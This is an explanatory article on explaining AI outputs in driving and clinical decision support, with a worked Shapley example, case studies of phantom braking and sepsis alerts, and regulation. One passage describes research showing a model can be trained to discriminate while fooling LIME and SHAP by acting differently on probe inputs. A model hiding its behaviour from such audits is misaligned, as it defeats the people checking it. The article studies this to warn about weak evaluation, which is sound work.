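# Useful explanations of AI in driving and clinical decision support, for developers and for users

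## Kinds of explanation and what is at stake in driving and medicine

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. An explanation is any information that accompanies an output for that purpose, such as coloured regions on an X-ray, a weighted list of lab results, a few similar past patients or a sentence on a car's screen. People need explanations because most current systems for driving and medical prediction learn their behaviour from data. That behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so reading the code does not show why a system produced an output. The people who want to know why are developers, who build the system and have to find its faults, and end users, who drive it, ride in it or treat patients with its advice.

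### A braking car and a patient who looks well

Tesla owners repeatedly told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that their cars braked unexpectedly at highway speed with cruise control on. They described sunny days, shadows across the road and an empty lane ahead. The cars lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which dates from the start of NHTSA's inquiry, records owners' complaints that the braking came without warning, at random and often repeatedly in a single drive. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the four-year inquiry, which covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the file because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it added that closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

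In a hospital, a doctor might open the record of a patient who is sitting up and talking, and find an alert that the patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The alert comes from clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a specific patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who worked with such an alert at a 285-bed American hospital. The clinicians said they would act before any symptom showed if they had clinical trial evidence, or if they had dismissed an alert and later found that the patient did have sepsis. The hospital's version of the system held back its alerts until the record contained an indicator of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians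 had something to verify.

The engineer, the passenger and the clinician would all ask "why?" about such an event, and they would mean different things by it.

An engineer wants to know which part of the system went wrong, and on what input, in order to fix it. In the Tesla case, NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar plus cameras to cameras alone. That gives an engineer something to investigate but doesn't help a driver at 70 miles per hour. The robotaxi company Zoox gave the regulator a more detailed account of two crashes in April 2024, in which a motorcycle ran into the back of a test car that had braked too hard. In Las Vegas, the software had braked excessively for a cyclist riding alongside, and in San Francisco it had wrongly predicted a collision. These two faults may need different repairs.

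A passenger cannot tell from the jolt alone whether a car braked for a real hazard or for nothing. Robotaxi riders report sudden stops (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*), and they want to know whether something was there and whether the ride is safe to continue. Sometimes the hazard is real, as in the case described in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), where a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

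When clinicians ask "why," they are asking about this patient and what to do next. Henry and colleagues' interviewees did not expect that understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They wanted to look at the patient, and one emergency physician wanted to know which population the developers had derived the tool from and whether the validation group resembled the physician's own patients. The interviews covered one hospital with an unusually well-accepted system, and people don't always know what would sway them. By contrast, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, reports that some distrusted sepsis alerts for reasons that included opaque algorithms and frequent false alarms.

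### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to explain a model is to use one that needs no separate explanation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional distinction between models that a person can follow from input to output, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, and deep neural networks, which need a second method to explain their outputs afterwards.

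Before adopting a learned system, the hospital in the sepsis study used a readable alert whose transparency did not make it useful. The alert fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction, so anyone could check by hand why it had gone off. Clinicians disliked it because it kept alerting on patients whose diagnosis was already clear; one doctor called it "irritating". Henry and colleagues could not measure its accuracy, but at other hospitals fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis. Across five hospitals using the learned system, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. It also covers only one crude rule and one good learned model, and a carefully built readable model might do far better than the rule did.

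Some users of the new system wrongly assumed that, like the tool they had used before, it only checked whether measurements crossed fixed thresholds. When people are given no explanation of a model, they come up with their own, often based on the last tool they used.

### Feature attribution, with a worked example

The most common explanation for a model too complex to read is a feature attribution, which gives each input, such as a lab value, word or pixel, a share of the output. Occlusion is a simple way to compute one. It removes an input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Another method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the case, fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's output for inputs close to that case, and uses the weights as the explanation.

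The best-known attribution method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Software for it is usually called SHAP. Suppose a sepsis model uses two factors, heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The predicted risk is 10% with neither factor known, 25% with lactate alone, 15% with heart rate alone, and 40% with both. The Shapley value divides the 30-point increase, from 10% to 40%, between the two factors.

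How much a factor adds depends on when it enters. The Shapley method goes through every possible order and averages.

| Order in which the factors enter | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Heart rate first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

Lactate gets 20 points and heart rate 10, which add up to 30. Separately the two factors raise the risk by 15 and 5 points, 20 in all; the other 10 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them evenly. For $d$ factors the general formula is

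$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of factor $i$, the sum runs over all $d!$ orders $\pi$, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of factors that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the model's prediction when it has only the factors in the set. Occlusion, applied to the same patient, would give lactate 40 − 15 = 25 points and heart rate 40 − 25 = 15. These sum to 40, more than the rise they are supposed to explain, because occlusion counts the joint effect twice.

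The number of factor combinations doubles with each added factor. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 factors. Programs then sample some of the orders or use the structure of the model. For models built from decision trees, a faster exact method exists.

A subtler difficulty is that the model needs a heart rate even for a prediction "with lactate alone", so the software has to fill one in. It can average over the heart rates of patients with similar lactate, or of all patients. Because sick people tend to have both values raised, the two choices give different predictions. If the second choice lowered the prediction with lactate alone from 25% to 20%, lactate's share would fall to 17.5 points and heart rate's would rise to 12.5, although the model and the patient had not changed. Sarpong and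 Commey argue that both results are correct answers to different questions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should say which question it answers. The choice of method matters a good deal in practice. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking.

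The 20 points for lactate describe the model's arithmetic. They do not show that lactate causes sepsis or that lowering it would help the patient. They also do not show what the model would predict for a slightly lower lactate, because the share averages comparisons between the value being known and unknown, not between one value and another. Sarpong and Commey have found all of these misreadings, or similar ones, in published applied work. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the same warning for sepsis models, whose inputs can include the drugs a patient is receiving. Doctors give certain drugs to patients who already seem very ill, so a model may learn that such a drug predicts a bad outcome and give it many points. A reader who took those points to mean that the drug is harmful might stop a treatment that was keeping the patient alive.

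### Heatmaps, similar cases, counterfactuals and stated reasons

A single pixel means little, so attributions for images are usually shown as a heatmap, which colours the regions that counted most. A common technique, Grad-CAM, works on networks that pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where a particular pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much a small increase in a cell would change the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, averaged over the grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original image as colour.

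A Grad-CAM heatmap shows roughly which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not which feature in that part mattered. A warm patch over the lower left lung could reflect fluid, a rib or a pacemaker wire. Sarpong and Commey note that Grad-CAM's averaging step can also produce maps that do not match what drove the prediction, which is one reason researchers have developed tests for heatmaps.

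Example-based explanations show past cases instead of scores. A network converts each image or record into a long list of numbers as it processes it, and software can store these lists for past cases and retrieve those closest to the new one. A radiologist then sees, for example, three earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses, and an engineer sees earlier clips in which the car's internal state resembled its state at the moment of braking. Some models make this comparison part of their prediction, scoring an image by how closely its parts resemble parts of training images. However, closeness depends on how the network represents the cases, so two scans may be close simply because the same machine took them.

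A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. A program searches for one by altering the input step by step, running the model each time, and looking for the smallest change that alters the result. For the sepsis patient, the explanation might be that there would have been no alert if the lactate had been 2 instead of 4. For the Tesla, an engineer could erase the shadow from the recorded camera images and run the software again; if the car no longer brakes, the shadow affected the model's output. There is usually more than one counterfactual, since a lower heart rate might also have prevented the alert, and the search has to avoid combinations that could not occur in a real patient or on a real road. Like the Shapley shares, a counterfactual describes the model, so lowering the lactate value in the record would stop the alert without treating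 the infection.

Stated reasons are the sentences a language model writes before or with its answer, also called a chain of thought. They are the easiest kind of explanation to read but the hardest to verify, because a model produces them like any other text, by predicting likely next words. Nothing in that procedure ensures that they match the computation behind the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they give. The same doubt now arises in driving with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path.

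### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either property without the other, and a single X-ray can illustrate both cases.

Suppose a network has learned to detect pneumonia from images taken at two hospitals. One treats far more pneumonia, and its films show a small metal marker in the corner. The marker predicts the diagnosis in the training data, and the network uses it. Such a pattern, which works in the training data but is not a valid reason for the answer, is called a shortcut. A heatmap that highlights a hazy area in the lung would be plausible to a radiologist but unfaithful, because the network did not use the haze. If the heatmap instead highlighted the marker, the radiologist would take it for a glitch. This implausible but faithful map is far more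 valuable to the developer, because it exposes a model that will fail at a third hospital.

Agreement with experts is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey make this point about a common evaluation that checks whether a heatmap falls inside a box drawn by a human annotator. A heatmap can score perfectly on this test while the model relies on something outside the box. They also describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can deliberately train a model to discriminate against people in real cases while LIME and SHAP return explanations that don't reveal it. This works because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which look different enough from real data for the model to behave differently on them.

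### Who can still intervene

In medicine, these systems are designed so that a clinician decides how to act on the output, but whether a person has a similar role in a car depends on the level of automation. The engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system, as drivers did when they pressed the accelerator after their Teslas braked. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. From Level 4 up, nobody has to be ready to take over, although a Level 4 car drives only in certain places and conditions. A passenger in a driverless robotaxi can at most ask it to pull over.

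An explanation can help a Level 2 driver act if it comes early enough, while a robotaxi passenger can use it mainly to understand what has happened. But having a human at the controls does not guarantee that they will act in time. Zoox had a safety driver aboard in both of its April 2024 crashes.

Where a human can step in, it matters whether they do so at the right moments. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is better than one's own judgment and not following it when it is worse. Over-reliance is following it when it is worse, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is better. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance. One clinician told Henry et al. about seeing colleagues "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

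The definitions depend on who is right in each case, so counting how often people follow the machine cannot show whether they rely on it too much or too little. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of only 6 to 45% for most hospital alert systems. In a study that *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes, 180 nurses and 107 providers evaluated 362 sepsis alerts, and 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said that an alert had led to a change in the patient's management. These figures could reflect under-reliance, or good judgment if the alerts were mostly false or told the staff what they already knew. Both errors are possible with the sepsis system that had the 38% confirmation rate. A doctor who treated on every alert would treat many patients who do not have sepsis. The system also caught only 82% of sepsis cases, so a doctor who took the absence of an alert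 to mean no sepsis would miss some patients who have it. An explanation is useful if it helps people tell good advice from bad, and researchers have formulas for measuring that.

### Harm, haste and convincing mistakes

The phantom braking in the Tesla inquiry led to no known crashes, but hard braking by Zoox's cars did. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and that three of the four caused injuries. Zoox fixed the software and filed a recall. Sudden braking and swerving also hurt people inside test cars. Richman counts at least 24 such injuries in 2024 and 2025, drawing on US workplace-safety data obtained by the news site TechCrunch.

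In hospitals, delay is just as much a danger. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* cites a study of septic shock, the most severe stage of sepsis, in which 79.9% of patients treated within the first hour survived and each further hour of delay was associated with a 7.6% increase in mortality. Delay may not have caused all of that increase, because patients treated late may differ in other ways. Even so, the association explains why alerts are designed to come early, when the fewest signs are visible at the bedside.

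The same urgency limits what an explanation can do. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 30 metres a second, so the braking would be over before a driver had read a full sentence. Clinicians have only a little longer. The sepsis system could show which factors had weighed most, but Henry and colleagues found that competing demands left its users little time to look. Under that pressure, people will take in the explanation that reads fastest and sounds right, and a plausible explanation does both whether or not it is faithful.

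A wrong explanation can do more damage than none. A doctor who gets an alert with no explanation about a patient who looks well has to examine the patient. If the alert comes with a textbook reason that had nothing to do with the model's output, the doctor may feel that the checking is already done. Similarly, if engineers are told that a shadow triggered the braking when it was an overhead sign, they may retrain the car on shadows, see the complaint closed and ship software that still brakes under signs.

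## Deciding who needs an explanation and what they will do with it

When adding an explanation to a driving or medical system, it is safer to start from a person and ask, as Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) do in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, what the explanation must enable that person to understand and do. Teams often start from a method, such as a heatmap, because the software for it already exists. Engineers designed most of that software for debugging models, and Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) note in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that end users often misread its output or find nothing in it to act on.

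### Five things to write down first

Before choosing a method, the team should write down who will receive the explanation, what decision that person can make, how long they have to make it, what they can check for themselves, and which error the explanation should prevent. The error needs the most care. It should be something people can count, such as "treats a patient who does not have sepsis". "Low trust" is unsuitable because more trust is good only where the system warrants it.

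| Person | Decision open to them | Time | What they can check | Error to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Change the data or the model, or hold back a release | Days to months | Logs, and reruns of the model on altered inputs | Repairing the wrong cause |
| Safety driver in a test car | Brake, steer or leave the car alone | A second or two | The road and the mirrors | Overriding a correct manoeuvre, or letting a wrong one run |
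| Remote operator, who helps a stuck driverless car from a distance | Approve a path or keep the car stopped | Seconds to minutes | Camera feeds and the map | Sending the car past a real hazard |
| Passenger in a driverless car | Ask the car to pull over; later, complain or stop using the service | Seconds in the car, days afterwards | The view from the window | Getting out in traffic for no reason, or staying in a faulty car |
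| Clinician | Examine, test, treat or wait | Minutes for sepsis, longer for a routine scan | The patient, the record and the scan | Acting on a false alert, or dismissing a true one |
| Patient | Consent, refuse or seek a second opinion | Usually days | Their own symptoms and priorities, and what the doctor tells them | Agreeing to a treatment for a reason that does not apply to them |
| Accident investigator | Name a cause, and press for a recall or a new rule | Weeks to years | Logs, video, wreckage and reruns | Blaming the wrong component or person |

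These entries are starting points that a team should replace with its own. A radiologist with a list of routine scans and an emergency physician with a sepsis alert are both clinicians, but they need separate rows. The times alone rule out some designs. Help for a safety driver has to come before the braking, for example as a display of the cyclists and cars the software has detected, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

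### A test of usefulness

An explanation has practical value for a decision only if it can improve what someone does. That person must therefore have a choice of actions, and the explanation must tend to lead them to a better one.

An explanation can change what people do and still do more harm than good. Of 100 alerts from the sepsis system in Henry and colleagues' study, about 38 would be right and 62 wrong. If an explanation led clinicians to dismiss 20 of the wrong alerts and 5 of the right ones, they would make fewer mistakes overall. But the explanation would do net good only if missing a patient with sepsis were less than four times as bad as examining a patient without it, and few doctors would accept that it is.

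Whether a decision is better also depends on what the person could know at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on why explanations rarely improve decisions, gives the example of two loan applications with identical details and identical advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes no sense to call the loan officer right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, so the fair standard is whether the AI was more likely to be right than the officer.

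Software can give a radiologist a useful explanation of a suspected lung nodule, a small round growth, by marking the slice and spot where it appears on a chest scan. The radiologist can then open that slice and see whether it shows a nodule or a blood vessel that looks round in cross-section. If it is a vessel, the patient avoids a follow-up scan and weeks of worry. The check takes less than a minute and relies on a skill the radiologist already has. The mark helps the radiologist reject a false finding, but it doesn't help them find a nodule that the software missed.

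When a robotaxi without controls brakes hard, its screen might show the passenger "Braking for cyclist" after the braking is over. The passenger could ask the car to pull over, but most would stay in their seats whether the message was true, false or missing. If a van hid the cyclist, they could not check the message either. The message therefore does not help them make a decision during the ride. "Sensor fault, stopping here, leave by the right-hand door" could help, because it tells them to do something they might otherwise get wrong.

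The passenger may still gain something from the message about the cyclist, such as comfort. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) write in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that when people feel they have no control, how safe they feel depends mainly on how much they trust the system. People without control also want answers. Molaei and colleagues told 17 participants that they could not take over the car, and these participants still asked more than 300 questions and disputed some of the car's decisions.

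The message could also give the passenger grounds for a complaint. If the screen showed a cyclist on an empty road, the passenger can report that and the time, and an investigator can compare the report with the car's log. Owners' complaints informed NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's phantom braking. The passenger has days to decide whether to complain, and the message has to be faithful to help with that decision. If the car showed the same soothing sentence after every hard stop, it would comfort passengers but give them nothing to report.

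### Whether to require an explanation with every output

A regulator could require an explanation with every AI output without first deciding who needs it and what they will do with it. Researchers have argued for years about whether such a requirement would protect patients.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) oppose using explainable AI for single decisions. They object to heatmaps because a clinician has to guess which feature in the coloured region mattered, will most likely pick the one they would have found important, and then believes that the model agrees with them. They call instead for "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that no marginalised group bears a disproportionate share of the errors (quoted in Holm,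 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*).

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials show that the drugs work. Supporters of validation see no reason to hold software to a stricter standard. They add that a duty to explain would be hard to meet honestly. Many medical AI devices cleared by US regulators are too complex to interpret, and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that their manufacturers would in practice have to attach a second model that approximates the first. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that clinicians tend to read an explanation as a list of causes, and may then reject a good model because the list conflicts with what they know.

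A hospital that knows how many of its sepsis alerts prove right, and how many cases the system misses, can use those numbers to plan staffing and double checks. A list of the factors behind the system's prediction for one patient doesn't help with that planning.

Holm replies that accuracy is not always enough to justify acting on an output, and borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is likely to be better than the alternatives. In modern medicine, doctor and patient are expected to weigh such a choice together, and Holm argues that they cannot do so without a reason for the recommendation. Holm limits the claim to shared decisions of this kind and accepts that validation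 may be enough for other decisions.

The example shows that the patient needs a reason, but not that current explanation methods can supply one. A feature attribution would show her how the model's score divides among her age, tumour size and test results, but she wants to know what the operation would do for her. If trials answer that, her doctor can cite them without mentioning the model. If only the model's ranking supports the operation, Holm's point is strong, because the patient would be agreeing to irreversible surgery on that basis alone. Holm answers the objection that after-the-fact explanations distort the model by arguing that the ideal gas law also simplifies and still explains how gases behave. That is a fair defence of approximation in general, but physicists know under which conditions the gas law fails, and users of heatmaps seldom know when heatmaps do.

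Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think a hospital can insist on both validation and explanation instead of choosing between them. They point out that an AI model may become unreliable when its input data change, so a good trial result does not guarantee that it will stay reliable. A clinician who sees from the explanation that the system treated a worrying lab result as harmless can disregard the prediction for that patient and report the problem. They accept much of the criticism of heatmaps, but argue that entries in a patient record, such as a glucose level, have a clear meaning that a clinician can judge. They respond to the comparison with drugs by arguing that AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because it can fail in ways the operator has to recognise.

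In their article, they argue that clinicians could catch errors this way, but they don't measure how often this happens. (Cinà also declared working part-time for the company Pacmed during the research.) Clinicians' desire for explanations doesn't show that they would use them to catch errors either. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses. They valued explanations but were not much troubled when two methods explained the same correct alert differently, which should have concerned anyone using the explanation to check the alert.

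The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour, which is the developer's work. The argument from validation is also of little use to an accident investigator, because a low crash rate cannot show why a Zoox car braked for a cyclist riding alongside it. The two sides still disagree about the explanations that end users see at the moment of decision.

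### Explanations that let the user check the answer

For that remaining case, Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI answers whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and the person has to accept or reject the answer. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the AI blindly or solve the maze alone. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a route takes time proportional to its length, while finding one may take a long search. The same gap exists in NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

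Verification pays even when the AI is poor. Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right and $h$ the share the person gets right alone. Suppose that the explanation always lets the person recognise a correct answer, and that the person solves the remaining cases as well as any others. The two together then get

$$a+(1-a)\,h$$

of the cases right. This is more than $h$ by $a(1-h)$ and more than $a$ by $h(1-a)$, so the pair beats both of its members unless one of them is always right or always wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. It would still lift a person from 80% to 82%, and a weaker person from 50% to 55%. The formula leaves out the time spent on checking, which could easily outweigh a gain of two points.

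Most explanations do not allow such a check. A program judging whether a film review is positive might highlight "the special effects wowed me". Those words are positive, but the review may go on to call the film terrible. The same kind of explanation can be enough for a different question. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable source settles it.

A visibly bad explanation can also warn the user, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect such warnings to help little, for two reasons. An AI often gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, so the user gets no warning. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the user may then reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the whole problem unaided.

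Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. None of the tasks involves driving, and the only medical one is sepsis treatment, where the explanations did not help.

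By this argument, an explanation can help a clinician verify a finding but not a forecast. A radiologist can verify a nodule on a scan, and a physician can verify that the lactate in the record is 4, but no explanation lets them verify today that the patient will deteriorate tomorrow. Henry and colleagues' hospital partly avoided this problem by tying its alerts to signs of organ dysfunction, which staff could confirm.

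A user judging a recommendation also needs to compare it with the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit does not prove that it is the nearest, because the route to another might be shorter. They predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest route to each one. The same should hold for treatments, because reasons in favour of one antibiotic do not show a doctor that it is better than another.

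If the argument is right, faithfulness matters less to this clinician than most researchers assume, because whether the nodule is on the scan does not depend on why the network reported it. Faithfulness matters more to developers and accident investigators, because they will repair or blame whatever the explanation identifies.

### What US law requires for clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate clinical decision support software as a medical device based partly on whether clinicians can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation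 independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding guidance on these conditions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the 29 January version, gives the FDA's recommendations for independent review. The maker should state whom the software is for and which inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the method works, which data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies. For the individual patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected values. The FDA does not ask for heatmaps or Shapley values. Much of what it recommends is evidence of validation, which Ghassemi's group wanted clinicians to have. This information would also have answered the emergency physician in Henry and colleagues' study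 who asked which population the sepsis tool came from.

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the FDA considers that a hurried clinician has no time for review and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA's March 2026 slide presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, classifies an alert for sepsis or stroke as a device. A tool that estimates the future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but a version that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours cannot. Software that reads X-rays or scans is always a device, however well it explains its output. The exemption therefore serves clinicians who have time to think, but not patients directly, because software that advises patients counts as a device.

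The 2026 guidance also relaxed the rule for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician then has no list to compare, so being able to review the basis for the recommendation matters more.

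### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisation using them, such as a hospital, can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14, the person who supervises the system, usually the clinician in a hospital, must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which mainly help developers and investigators.

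Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role in that decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, rather than through Annex III, so a patient whose scan an AI has read will usually have no claim under Article 86.

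None of these high-risk duties binds a hospital or manufacturer yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the EU postponed the deadlines partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By that update, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared. Manufacturers therefore still lack an official standard for what an interpretable output looks like.

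These articles mostly don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a similar arrangement, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of medical-device rules that would also change the Act's list of product laws (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Makers of clinical software should check which part of the list covers them before they plan for 2028.

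### What driving rules require a car to record and communicate

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must show the driver whether the system is active and give a clear request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts slowing to a stop. The driver needs to know that they must act, but the regulation does not require the car to explain fully why.

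Instead, a recorder in the car must store when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre, with a code for the cause where one applies. Investigators can use this to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of a crash. The regulation does not require the recorder to store how the software classified an obstacle, which a developer would need to find the fault. German road-traffic law similarly requires cars with such systems to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system. In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which also helps investigators. None of these rules gives a robotaxi passenger the right to learn why the car braked.

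## Using explanations to find faults in clinical models

Unlike a clinician responding to an alert, a developer has weeks to work, thousands of past cases, and the freedom to change an input and run the model again. The developer can therefore treat an explanation as a possible sign of a fault and investigate it. The faults most worth looking for are shortcuts, because a model that uses one can score well on all the usual tests.

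### From a failure to a tested repair

Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors drain it through a tube. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube already in place, which is much easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a network could learn to detect the tube and then miss emergency patients who do not yet have one. A developer who suspects a fault in such a network could proceed as follows (the numbers are invented).

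1. Collect the failures and sort them by hospital, department, scanner, age, sex and treatment. Suppose the network misses 40 of 200 pneumothoraces, mostly in the emergency department.
2. Form a guess from the explanations. Heatmaps of the correct detections often cover the tube, so perhaps the network relies on it.
3. Test the guess. Edit the tube out of the X-rays, run the network again, and compare the result with editing out a strip of the same size elsewhere. Alternatively, compare patient groups: the network might catch 95 of 100 pneumothoraces with a tube and 65 of 100 without.
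4. Repair the data or the model, for example by adding X-rays of untreated patients to the training set.
5. Repeat the test on the repaired network, then run it on data from hospitals that supplied no training images, and report patients with and without a tube separately.

The heatmap suggests the fault, but only the third step, editing the image, can establish it. A tube often lies right beside the trapped air, so a coloured patch may cover both. Comparing patient groups is weaker evidence than editing, because patients without a tube may have smaller pneumothoraces that are harder for any reader to see. Editing can also mislead, because the network may react to the smudge the edit leaves, so the developer needs the control strip. If the score hardly changes, the network may still rely on the tube when it is present, and use another sign of treatment when it is removed, such as a label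 that marks a portable scanner.

Separate reporting matters in the last step because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so a network that detects tubes could do well at a new hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports a more thorough retest, of models trained on one British dataset and tested on patients from an independent hospital trust in Leeds and from a Spanish hospital. It also breaks down the results by patient factors such as smoking history, and regroups Leeds patients who had other kinds of pneumonia to check for confusion between the diseases.

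### The asthma rule

The best-known fault of this kind turned up in the mid-1990s, in a large American project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

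Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. Using this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

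The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find and change the weight for asthma.

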